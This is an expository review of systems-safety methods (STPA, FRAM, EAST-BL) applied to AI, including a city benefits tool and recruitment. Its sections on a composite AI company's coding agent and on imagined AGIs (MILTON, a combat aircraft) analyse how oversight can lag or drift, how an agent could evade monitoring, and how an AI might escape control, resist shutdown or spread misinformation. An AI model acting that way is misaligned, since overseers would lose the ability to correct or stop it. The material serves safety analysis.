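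The scenarios in the fourth step can form a single sequence of events. Suppose a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, a possibility that one of the ombudsman's staff raised. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends refusal. The caseworker may show automation bias, trusting the recommendation because Avola seems only to implement the law. The organisation may reinforce this bias by making disagreement inconvenient, since the caseworker may be short of time and may have to write a justification that quality assurance staff will check.

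The applicant then complains, and the city passes the complaint to the applicant's caseworker. Even if the caseworker corrects the decision, nobody may notice that other applicants have the same problem, because the city keeps no error figures for Avola. The applicant could turn to the ombudsman, who might ask how the contractor translated the law into rules. The city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" before deployment but gives no details. A court case would need evidence of wrongdoing, but the public register shows only "Yes" beside each of the two risk assessments.

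The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city. It contained no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. The answer to a question about error measures, however, was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

Nobody observed the whole chain of events, and it may never have occurred. But the city does lack error figures and, if the staff member who described the procedure was right, it sends complaints back to the same caseworker. The city could correct both problems without waiting to find out whether an applicant has lost benefits because of them.

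The outsiders' contribution is harder to judge. De Troya and colleagues say the scenarios would not have been evident from the register alone, but that is a low standard. The missing error figures came from an internal document and the handling of complaints from an interview with city staff, so an analyst with the same access might have found both without a workshop. The outsiders did raise the out-of-date database and the pressures on caseworkers, which the city's own staff perhaps had less reason to mention.

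### Adapting the method to machine learning

Engineers developed STPA for systems with a written specification of their intended behaviour. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data, so there may be no specification to analyse. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues therefore treated the developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. Failing to define a measure of social harm then counts as an unsafe control action, just as failing to close a valve would. They applied this approach to police facial recognition, for which they listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, and to a score that American doctors and pharmacists use to judge whether a patient might misuse prescription drugs. They had no direct access to either system and worked from manuals, patents and published research.

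In the prescription case, STPA soon exposed a mismatch between the official aim, which was to prevent addiction and overdoses, and the score's target, which was drug diversion (the illegal distribution or misuse of prescribed drugs). If a doctor turns a patient away because of a high score, the patient might look for something more dangerous elsewhere. Other researchers had already identified the mismatch with much more effort, so the case shows that STPA can lead quickly to a known problem, but not that the team would have found an unknown one.

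In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon worked through the method more systematically and recorded what they had to change at each step. Their three cases were an alert for sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns by trial and error how much insulin a pump should deliver, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. The sepsis alert only advises a doctor, whereas the insulin program acts on its own.

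In the first step, Rismani and colleagues had to widen the list of losses. STPA has always covered deaths, such as those an insulin pump can cause, but artists were more concerned about a loss of creativity or diversity in their work. The boundary was harder to settle. Developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what a model learns from them, so a boundary around the model would enclose something nobody can properly direct. The researchers instead drew boundaries around processes, such as collecting data or using the alert in a clinic. This gave three boundaries for each system and nine diagrams in all.

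The second step produced the most interesting change, which concerns where the sepsis alert belongs in the diagram. Doctors who are free to ignore the alert are in control and can treat it as information. But if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert is directing them and belongs above them in the diagram, which changes the hazards. An analyst who relies on the label "decision support" could miss this. The Dutch city uses that label for Avola, but if caseworkers have to defend every disagreement with it in writing, Avola may have more control over them than the official diagram would show.

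The search for unsafe control actions needed almost no adaptation, although the reasons an action was unsafe were often organisational. In the image-generator case, for example, developers might receive safety requirements too late to meet them before launch. In the last step, the team added a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do while the safeguards stay the same. They also repeatedly found that the people who built a model had no feedback channel to the people who had collected its data, who had often worked in a different group and at a different time.

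These cases show that analysts can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI. The team checked the resulting lists against published research and specialists' opinions, not against later events, so the cases do not show that the lists are complete or that the hazards would occur. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a scenario from an existing safety argument for advanced AI and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

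Researchers have also used STPA on AI coding agents, but it is still hard to apply to organisations with many agents. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes at each point of a simple control loop. They acknowledge that they have not fully dealt with multiple AI agents, controllers that are part human and part AI, or systems with no single controller. A company in which staff and agents pass work back and forth could have all three.

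### Fairness hazards in recruitment

An organisation can also treat unfairness as a hazard. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) does this for recruitment in two organisations. It adapts Preliminary Hazard Analysis, an older technique in which engineers list hazards early in a design, rate how likely and how serious they are, and propose remedies. Its diagrams therefore show the order of the work and who does each part, rather than commands and feedback as in STPA. The study is useful here mainly because the people who ran the process judged the results.

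One organisation was an international machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees. The other was a school with about 150 staff that had opened within a Swiss public university in 2025. The researchers interviewed the manufacturer's head of human resources and two human resources specialists at the school, for two hours in each case. They then drew each recruitment process as a flow chart and sent the interviewees a description of it to correct. The manufacturer's chart had 35 activities and 10 decision points, and the school's had 58 and 12.

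Two of the researchers separately marked hazards on printed copies of the charts and then met to compare them.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the final list | 15 | 14 |
| Found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Found by one analyst only | 8 | 8 |
| Share of process elements affected | about 27% | about 17% |

More than half the hazards on each list came from only one of the two analysts, so a third analyst might well have found more. The analysts also kept every hazard either had proposed, which suggests that their discussion worked better for adding hazards than for removing doubtful ones.

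Only four of the 29 hazards directly involved AI. Both organisations used AI to write recruitment material, which might repeat stereotypes. The school also used it to draft interview questions, which might stress qualities irrelevant to the job. The fourth hazard was that a candidate might prepare with the same language model as the school and so find the questions familiar. Testing the model for bias would not reveal this advantage, because it comes from the school and the candidate using the same model for different purposes.

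Most of the other hazards would exist without AI. A manager could write a job description to fit a favoured candidate, reviewers could be tired by the time they reached the last application, and senior members of a committee could dominate the discussion. The proposed remedies were also ordinary, such as scoring guides, independent reviews and written reasons for exceptions.

The manufacturer's head of human resources accepted most of the hazards as realistic and could think of none that the analysts had missed. She agreed that the layout of a CV can sway a reviewer, but she rejected one remedy, a standard application form, because she thought it was too impersonal a way for a company like hers to greet a candidate.

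The specialists at the school also corrected the analysts' finding that nobody was responsible for checking that recruitment followed the proper procedure. One of the specialists supervised the whole process for professorships, and no appointment could go through without the necessary approvals. Several of the proposed safeguards were already in place. The specialists added that the chart had left out informal and exceptional staffing cases, in what one of them called the "messy world around these processes".

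So the school's chart omitted both a real control and a real risk, even though the specialists had already checked a description of the process. People evidently notice different things when faced with a specific accusation than when checking a description for mistakes.

Practitioners in both organisations said the exercise had made them think about problems they had overlooked. Their judgement has limits, since they were assessing their own departments and no job applicants took part. Broccia and colleagues were also testing their own method. Neither organisation implemented the remedies during the study, so nobody yet knows whether they would make recruitment fairer.

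### What the diagram leaves out

The school's experience points to a general weakness of control structures. Analysts build them from documents and interviews with the people in charge, so they mostly show how control is supposed to work. The map of Avola shows that a caseworker can overrule the program, but no caseworker was there to say how often that happens. A second weakness, which Rismani and colleagues point out, is that the notation represents every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a manager giving orders better than two colleagues who decide together or follow each other's example.

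A control structure also contains no probabilities. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a facial recognition system with 99.9 per cent accuracy, used on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, would misidentify 5,400 of them. STPA can show that a false match might lead to a wrongful arrest, but estimating the number of misidentifications requires the accuracy rate and the population size. Meaningful probabilities are often hard to obtain because neither software nor people fail at random, but a manager who can afford only one remedy still has to decide which one to choose.

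Broccia and colleagues offer a partial solution with a table that combines verbal ratings of impact and likelihood into a level of risk. A "possible" hazard with "high" impact, for instance, carries a "medium-high" risk. They did not test whether other analysts would choose the same words. A control structure also does not show how risk builds up over months, as it did at Bhopal. *An STPA Primer* suggests adding a system dynamics model to show this, because it simulates how quantities accumulate and decrease over time.

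The work takes time and knowledge. For the insulin case, one researcher met two specialists every month for eight months, and the image-generator case required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Jatho and colleagues, whose team had one sociologist and several machine learning researchers, say the sociologist's involvement improved both their analyses. They warn that the results depend on the team's expertise much more than in a conventional safety analysis. Other researchers have begun to measure how much analysts agree and whether AI can do some of the work.

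The analysis also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague, because it was unclear whether a given hazard could be controlled within it. They narrowed it to making and publishing a particular piece of work, where an artist chooses the prompt, a filter screens the result and someone decides whether to release it. Limiting the analysis to what people can control keeps it practical, but may exclude the reasons they control it badly. In the Dutch city, the gaps in the fundamental rights assessment were probably due to a lack of expertise or resources. If the city's budget lies outside the boundary, the obvious recommendation is a more thorough assessment by the same overstretched staff.

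## Models of linked activities and information flows

Much of an organisation's work proceeds without anyone giving orders. For example, a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure, a program turns the measurement into a score, and a doctor reads the score two hours later. A control structure represents such work poorly because its arrows stand for commands and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) instead treats work as a set of linked activities, and analysts use it to find out how ordinary variation in several activities could combine. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork with Broken Links (EAST-BL) treats work as a flow of information, and analysts use it to examine what would happen if each piece of information failed to arrive.

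### How FRAM works

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel first published the principles of FRAM in 2004 and brought the theory together in a 2012 book, according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. He started from the observation that work never goes exactly to plan, because procedures cannot anticipate every condition. People therefore adjust what they do to the time, staff and information they have. *Where the rubber meets the road*, a paper on putting clinical guidelines into practice, points out that most of these adjustments end well and look correct afterwards, while people call the few that end badly errors.

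*The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* states that success and failure come about in much the same way. For example, a nurse who postpones one patient's measurements to help another who has fallen does the same thing whether the night ends well or badly. Analysts who want to know how a ward might fail should therefore study an ordinary shift.

In *FRAM Handbook*, Hollnagel (2018) contrasts his method with several ways of analysing accidents, including STAMP, that he says concentrate on why something went wrong. This is a little unfair to STPA, which analysts use before anything has gone wrong. But STPA analysts do begin by looking for unsafe actions, whereas FRAM analysts can begin with a day on which everyone does an acceptable job.

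They first list the activities, which FRAM calls functions, and describe each by up to six aspects. The definitions below follow Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017), who used FRAM to study city transport. The example is a nurse on the hospital ward assessing a patient after an alert.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it transforms | The alert on the screen |
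| Output | The result | A call to the doctor |
| Precondition | What must be in place before it can start | The patient's record is open |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The nurse's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The protocol |
| Time | Limits on when it starts or how long it takes | Within 15 minutes of the alert |

Two activities are coupled when the output of the first supplies any of the other five aspects of the second. The nurse's call is the input to the doctor's visit. The manager's rota is an output that the nurse's work uses as a resource, and the committee's protocol is an output that acts as a control on her work. An ordinary flow chart would show the call but probably not the rota or the committee. *Introduction to FRAM* advises analysts to fill in only the relevant aspects at first and add more later.

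The analysts then consider how each output varies. It may be late or imprecise because someone is tired, a colleague expects a quick answer or a department is short of money. The next activity may absorb the variation or amplify it.

Suppose a doctor must see a deteriorating patient within 90 minutes. Taking the measurements, entering them, assessing the patient and waiting for the doctor normally take 15 minutes each, or an hour in all. Any of the four can take 30 minutes, and nobody would call that a failure. If all four take that long, the doctor arrives after two hours. This would be rare if the delays were unrelated, but a busy night slows both the nurses and the doctor.

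Hollnagel took the word "resonance" from physics, where small pushes at the right moments build up a large swing. FRAM uses it as a metaphor and gives no equation for it. To quantify it, Bellini and colleagues defined a "variability rate", the amount of variation that an activity can absorb from the one before it without its own output becoming significantly more variable. A doctor with a free half-hour has a higher rate than one with a full schedule. They concluded that connected devices and communities would help a city's transport absorb the disruption of a flash flood. Where they had no data, they relied on expert judgement, and those figures are still opinions, though easier to compare.

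*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes FRAM as one of the most widely used methods of its kind. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, because it is meant to capture "work-as-done", whereas procedures describe "work-as-imagined". For example, *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* reports a FRAM model of wound care, based on 28 observations and intended to show what a robotic assistant would have to cope with.

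The difference can matter for safety. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of a veterinary hospital, cites earlier research on the double-checking of medicines. Time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources led staff to skip the second check or do it superficially, which left fewer effective safeguards than the two that existed on paper.

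### An AI company rebuilt from public documents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies FRAM and two related methods to an AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. Such a company has particular reason to be careful, because the agent may be changing the software used to train and test its successors.

The company is a composite that the researchers assembled from safety frameworks, risk reports and accounts of monitoring published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Californian and European law. They do not claim that any real company works exactly like this.

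The researchers define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, inspect, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. An organisation could slip into this state without any dramatic event. The researchers assume that the company already protects its sensitive systems, monitors the agent, has people review its code, restricts what it can reach and lets staff report problems, and they ask what could still go wrong.

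They did not try to calculate a probability, because there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into measurable steps and there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate.

### Duties without an owner

One of the two related methods was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Cody Fleming developed in a 2015 thesis at MIT. Engineers use it on a "concept of operations", a document that explains who will control what in a system before anyone designs it in detail. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public sources.

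They then recorded the controller, the action, the thing controlled and the feedback for each relationship. They wrote "absent" where the sources did not show who was responsible. They found 21 relationships and about 50 points where the published account was incomplete or inconsistent.

The sources describe everyday enforcement quite fully, including the monitoring and the review of code. They are much thinner on who is responsible for the rules. Four duties had no named owner:

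- keeping the policy on what the AI may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to learn who does them. The sources also name the mechanisms that enforce limits on the agent, but not the people who write those limits. This matters because reviewers look at one change at a time. If the company grants 50 small exceptions in a year, each may be reasonable, but nobody in the published account is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

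Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer may allow a model into internal use before its audit is complete, but that nobody has a matching power to reduce its use. According to their table, however, the same officer makes general decisions about scaling, which include restricting deployment. Only the narrower power to pause or restrict a model already in use is assigned to nobody.

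The researchers stress that a duty with no publicly named owner may still have one inside the company. In a second pass, they compared the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each as met, violated or unknown. They treat every "unknown" as something a company should disclose.

An organisation with access to its own records could do the same exercise in an afternoon or two. Staff would go through the AI policy and write beside each verb the name of whoever carries out that action. They would have difficulty with a sentence such as "access will be reviewed regularly", because it leaves out who does the reviewing.

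### The right order at the wrong time

For the STPA part of the study, the researchers drew a small control structure with a safety oversight team, a software engineer, the AI agent and the company's code. They focused mainly on one unsafe control action, in which the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

The team can reach this point without any mistake in judgement. The warning may wait in a queue, or the team may see the problem at once but need approval from someone who is in a meeting. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before people review a case. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. If most of the delay came from the approval, a better detector would not help much, and managers who tested only the detector could choose the wrong remedy.

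Carlucci and colleagues conclude from this that oversight should work faster than the agent can do anything that matters for safety. If it cannot, they say, the company should slow the agent down or hold back its output until someone has checked it. Managers may dislike both options, since speed is usually the reason for using the agent.

The researchers used a language model to draft about 250 scenarios, checked them, and had another instance of the model group them into 35 types. Many would be familiar in any workplace. For example, two teams each assume the other is watching, or an employee knows the agent should be stopped but expects to be blamed for the lost work. In another example, people respond less readily to a warning after a false alarm.

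### Six activities and four patterns

The FRAM model of the same company has six activities. The researchers treated the last two in the table as background conditions that stay stable during a single coding task.

| Activity | Who or what does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Instructions, approvals and a proposed change |
| Write and run code | AI agent | Code, an explanation of the code, and logs |
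| Integrate changes | Automated checks and a human reviewer | Accepted code |
| Monitor the agent | Automated monitors and human analysts | A risk score |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, access and logging |
| Set policies | Safety team and management | Permissions, review rules, alert thresholds and training |

The decision to accept a change depends on four of the other activities. The reviewer sees the developer's proposal and the agent's code and explanation, follows the review rules, and is supposed to consider the monitor's risk score. But monitoring happens after the agent finishes a session, so the score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. Although the FRAM diagram shows the score as a control on the review, a late score can only help the company find the problem afterwards.

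Carlucci and colleagues used these couplings to derive four patterns that can occur even if nothing breaks. They call them correlated control drift, model swap discontinuity, codebase saturation and rationale-anchored review.

Correlated drift begins with the policies, which shape the work of the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitors at once. Over several months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate. Staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the number of proposed changes grows. Each decision has a sensible reason, but the reasons are similar (saving time, reducing false alarms, growing trust), so the safeguards loosen together.

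When several checks slacken together, the share of harmful changes that get past all of them rises faster than the share missed by any one check. If three independent checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, together they miss one in a thousand. If each slackens until it misses 20 per cent, together they miss eight in a thousand. A manager who watched only one check would see its misses double, while the number of harmful changes getting through had risen eightfold. The lack of a policy owner matters here because only an owner would be in a position to see all the checks at once.

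In the model swap pattern, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly because the company gives its staff a new model, perhaps before it has finished testing it. The analysts' thresholds and the reviewers' habits still fit the old model. Because the company makes the change itself, it could delay the new model until the monitors are ready for it. An outside customer might not know that a supplier had changed the model.

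Codebase saturation takes longer. The agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more, and each accepted change adds to what it reads next time. After a year, the agent may have written much of the code, documentation and tests. Suppose its code routinely fails to handle leap years. Its tests would probably leave them out as well, and a reviewer who compared a new change with the surrounding code would find nothing unusual, because that code would have the same fault.

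Review can go wrong because the agent's explanation arrives together with its code. A reviewer who reads that a change "removes a redundant check" may look for evidence that the code removes the check, without asking whether the check was redundant. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the explanation can steer careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. Only observation can settle whether review degrades in this way, and a company could test it cheaply by hiding the explanation from half its reviewers until they had read the code.

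### How far the company model can be trusted

The main weakness of this FRAM model is that the researchers did not observe the work. They used documents about how companies intend to supervise their agents, which describe work-as-imagined. They say that the patterns follow from how the activities depend on one another, but that only the companies have the data to show whether any of these patterns is occurring.

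FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. It does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid oversight, and the researchers leave this out of the four patterns. Even if a company gets a reassuring result, safeguards that hold up against ordinary drift might still fail against an agent working against them.

Carlucci and colleagues also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology is the steady part of a system and people are the variable part. A coding agent, like a person, can produce excellent work on one task and subtly wrong work on the next, but it works at machine speed. They allowed the agent to vary and suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for activities of this kind. Nobody yet knows whether the usual ways of describing human variation suit an AI agent, which doesn't get tired or worry about its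 reputation.

FRAM's contribution is also difficult to judge. A language model helped the researchers find couplings and suggest patterns, and someone with software experience might have thought of the misleading explanation without a diagram. The diagram seems most useful for correlated drift, because it shows one activity feeding four others. The researchers could still reject candidate patterns, and they discarded two, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management under another name.

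The researchers chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how often anything happens or how much harm it does. They name measurements that would help a company do so, including the share of the agent's work that the monitors cover, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of proposed changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the permissions. Because some of these figures could reveal weaknesses, they recommend that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

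### Breaking the links

FRAM analysts look at how an output varies, whereas EAST-BL analysts make the cruder assumption that a piece of information either arrives or doesn't. This simplification lets them work through a large system link by link.

The method builds on Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which Neville Stanton and other researchers have used to study air traffic control, submarine control rooms and military command. EAST represents a system as three networks. A task network shows which tasks depend on one another. A social network shows which agents (people, organisations or machines) communicate. An information network shows what the agents need to know and how those pieces of knowledge relate.

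The analysts then combine the networks by labelling each link with the information that should pass along it. On the ward, the link from the night nurse to the day nurse might carry "new medicine", "risk score" and "family's concerns". In the broken-links step, which Stanton and Catherine Harvey introduced in 2017, the analysts remove each item in turn and ask what could follow. If "new medicine" does not get through, the day nurse may take a normal pulse as a good sign when the medicine is masking a problem.

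This is tedious, but it directs attention to links that nobody worries about. It also covers departments and outside organisations, whereas most risk assessments concentrate on the people closest to the danger.

### An imagined road manager

In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) applied EAST-BL to MILTON, an imagined artificial general intelligence that manages the roads of an Australian state in about 2050. An artificial general intelligence is an AI that can do as wide a range of mental work as a person. MILTON controls driverless cars, signs, cameras and other road equipment, and a human team supervises it. Some people still drive, cycle and walk. The government owns MILTON and wants safer, faster, cleaner and cheaper roads.

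In three online workshops, the researchers worked out what such a system would do. They used Work Domain Analysis, which describes a workplace on several levels, from its purposes down to its physical equipment. They also used an existing control structure of Australian road transport. Six of them then spent two days building the networks.

The result had five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. The tasks were running the roads, running the AI, monitoring the roads, managing the AI and managing public relations. The agents included MILTON itself, cyclists, the police, insurers, the media and smartphone apps.

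One of the measures they calculated was density, the share of possible links that actually exist. If a network has n members and L one-way links, its density is

D = L / (n × (n − 1))

because each member could have a link to every member except itself. Five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20 links. The task network had 15, so its density was 15/20, or 0.75. McLean and colleagues take this to mean that the tasks are tightly coupled, and that poor work on one would soon affect the others. That is plausible, though a network of only five broad tasks is bound to look dense. Had they drawn the 37 sub-tasks as separate points, the figure might have been much lower.

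One analyst then broke the links and a second reviewed the results. They identified 141 risks from the task network and 222 from the social network, 363 in all. A risk could belong to several categories, so the category counts in the table add up to more than the totals. The table leaves out some categories, such as design and compliance.

| Category of risk | Task network | Social network | Both |
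|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| All risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

Most of the safety risks are simple. For instance, if crash data does not reach vehicle manufacturers, they cannot use it to design safer cars. The number of public relations risks is more surprising. Managing public relations was linked to every other task, and the researchers concluded that MILTON could lose public acceptance, and perhaps be taken out of use, if it failed to explain how it was performing. Testing only its traffic predictions would not have revealed this risk.

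Several of the 21 risks about MILTON leaving human control involve information that fails to pass between MILTON and its supervisors. If the supervisors' objectives do not reach MILTON, it may follow its own. If its plans do not reach the supervisors, they cannot tell whether to intervene. These failures explain why people might not notice or stop an escape, but not why MILTON would attempt one. To explain the attempt, McLean and colleagues rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Readers who doubt this argument can still accept that supervisors need to see MILTON's plans.

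The number of risks depends on how finely the researchers divided the information, so it does not measure danger. The 141 task risks come from 15 links, or about nine per link. If the researchers had split "traffic status" into speed, congestion and road closures, they would have found more risks on the same roads. Safety appears about nine times as often as loss of control, but this does not show that it is nine times as serious a concern.

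### The missing links in the social network

McLean and colleagues state that their social network included only links between MILTON and other agents, but the figures they report are too high for that. With 32 other agents and a link in each direction, such a network could have at most 64 links and a density of 0.06. They report 546 links and a density of 0.51. These figures fit a network in which any of the 33 agents can link to any other, which allows 33 × 32 = 1,056 links.

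The scores for individual agents also suggest a full network. They imply that the police send information to about 26 other agents, while MILTON sends it to about 19. The researchers probably drew all the links but broke only those to or from MILTON. Every example they give of a social risk has MILTON as the sender or the receiver.

If so, the analysts did not examine most of the network. They would not have asked what happens when the police fail to tell an ambulance crew about a crash, or when an insurer misunderstands a car manufacturer. McLean and colleagues accept that they missed further emergent risks because they left out interactions between other agents. This is a considerable gap in a study of emergence, since a problem that begins between two agents that never deal with MILTON could still reach it later.

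They also infer from the network that MILTON would have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians and would have to influence them through apps, the media and social media. Personal apps, the police and social media scored highest on their measures of how well connected each agent was. They are therefore concerned that MILTON might use misinformation to change how people travel, perhaps with a campaign to discourage human drivers. The misinformation would cause harm even though every link in the network was working.

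### An imagined combat aircraft

Several of the same researchers had already met this problem when they studied an uncrewed combat aircraft, also controlled by an imagined general intelligence. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) used a variant of Work Domain Analysis called Broken Nodes. Analysts take a description of the workplace's purposes, functions and equipment, and ask what would happen if each element failed or worked badly. The researchers concluded that the most critical risks came from the AI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

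Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, combined Broken Nodes with EAST-BL for an aircraft of the same kind and sorted the risks into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment
- superintelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, a word that usually means people losing abilities because machines have taken over the work

They judged that existing defence design processes could handle most of the performance risks. Conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or superintelligence, so they proposed new controls on developers, inside the AI, and in the wider system of people and institutions.

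This division is useful because it shows a defence ministry where its present procedures might be enough. It also suggests that the methods could miss some risks. An analyst who breaks a node or a link is looking for the effects of something going wrong, but an AI that does exactly what its goals require may leave every node and link intact. The researchers still found such risks, but they knew the AI safety literature, where these risks are prominent. Another team with the same diagrams and less of that knowledge might have missed them.

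### What an imagined system can show

Researchers who design for work that does not yet exist cannot observe that work, and the new technology will probably change it. They call this the envisioned world problem. McLean and colleagues modelled a future with agents that exist today, such as insurers, local councils and the police, and added an AI called MILTON. By 2050, some of the existing agents might have merged, disappeared or found unplanned ways of working with the AI.

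Modellers can still draw sound conditional conclusions about an imagined system. For example, people can supervise MILTON only if they can see its plans, and this is true whether or not anyone ever builds it. Designers can turn such conclusions into requirements while changing the design only means redrawing a diagram. Adding a link missing from the design may be much harder once the state has bought the cameras and signed the contracts.

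The analysis of MILTON cannot show how often a link would break, which risk deserves money first, or whether the list of risks is complete. No one outside McLean's research team checked the networks or the risks. The researchers explain that no experts were available because nobody was developing such a system. That is true of MILTON as a whole, but traffic controllers, police officers and ambulance crews could have checked the parts of the network that describe their own work.

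The AI company in the study by Carlucci and colleagues is a composite, but it is easier to check than MILTON. A real developer could now compare the model with its own records, count its permission exceptions and see whether anyone is responsible for them. The nearest equivalent for MILTON would be to take a traffic centre that already uses some AI, predict the effects of its broken links, and compare the predictions with its incident reports. Researchers have run tests of this general kind on EAST-BL, using existing systems.

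## Do different analysts find the same risks?

An organisation that pays for a hazard analysis has to decide how far to trust it. If a second team would have listed very different hazards, the first team's list reflects the analysts as well as the organisation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have tested how consistently different analysts find the same risks with several expert methods, including STPA and EAST-BL. The results are mediocre, though how much that matters is less clear.

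### How to score a list of risks

A method is reliable if it gives the same result each time. Researchers check this by asking one analyst to repeat an analysis some weeks later, or by asking several analysts to study the same system separately. A method is valid if its results match an outside standard, usually a reference list written by experts. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since two analysts can produce matching results that leave out the same risks, such as those that arise during a night shift.

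The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which has roots in the study of radar. Every possible risk falls into one of four groups:

| | On the reference list | Not on the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst names it | Hit (H) | False alarm (FA) |
| Analyst does not name it | Miss (M) | Correct rejection (CR) |

Suppose there are 200 possible risks, of which 40 are on the reference list. An analyst names 50 risks, and 20 of them are on the list. That makes 20 hits (H), 30 false alarms (FA), 20 misses (M) and 130 correct rejections (CR). The hit rate is H / (H + M), or 20/40 = 0.5. The false alarm rate is FA / (FA + CR), or 30/160 ≈ 0.19.

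Neither rate is enough alone, because an analyst who named all 200 risks would have a perfect hit rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two lists are unrelated. In the example it is (2,600 − 600) / √(50 × 40 × 160 × 150), or about 0.29. The researchers who have done most of this testing call 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. To measure reliability, they use the same formula but compare the analyst's list with the analyst's earlier list or a colleague's, instead of the reference list.

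The score depends on how many possible risks the researchers count. If they added 200 far-fetched risks that nobody named, the score of the analyst in the example would rise from 0.29 to 0.38, even though the analysis was the same.

### Tests of risk assessment methods

In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared STPA, EAST-BL and a newer method called Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System). Net-HARMS analysts ask what could go wrong in each task, and then what new risks, which they call emergent, could arise when the task risks interact.

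Three groups of participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers measured reliability by comparing people's first and second analyses, and validity by comparing the analyses with an expert reference. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods. Participants using STPA listed the most risks, but the differences in score between the methods were not statistically significant.

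The research team included Neville Stanton, who helped to create EAST-BL, and Paul Salmon, who helped to create Net-HARMS. They had some reason to hope for a better result, which makes the finding more believable. But the study tested only whether people agreed with themselves and with the experts, so it does not show how far they agreed with one another.

STPA did better in a smaller comparison, *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023). Four analysts studied the same invented workplace, each using a different method (STPA, Net-HARMS, EAST-BL or FRAM). The analyst using STPA had the highest hit rate and MCC. Because only one analyst used each method, this result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

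Practitioners have also struggled. In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues (2023) trained 67 healthcare workers in Queensland and asked them to use Net-HARMS to identify the risks of giving patients medicines. The workers' results compared poorly with an expert analysis, both for risks within a task and for emergent risks. Familiarity with hospital work was evidently not enough to produce good results.

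The choice of method also affects the risks analysts find. *Systems thinking-based risk assessment methods applied to sports performance* (2021) compared STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS in elite women's road cycling and reported different numbers and types of risk for each.

### Tests on past accidents

The most detailed figures are for methods of explaining past accidents. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested three of these methods in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024). In AcciMap, analysts place the factors behind an accident on levels, from government down to equipment, and draw links between the factors. STAMP-CAST is the counterpart of STPA for past accidents, so analysts look for failures of control and feedback. In AcciNet, the newest of the three, analysts assign the factors to a network of tasks.

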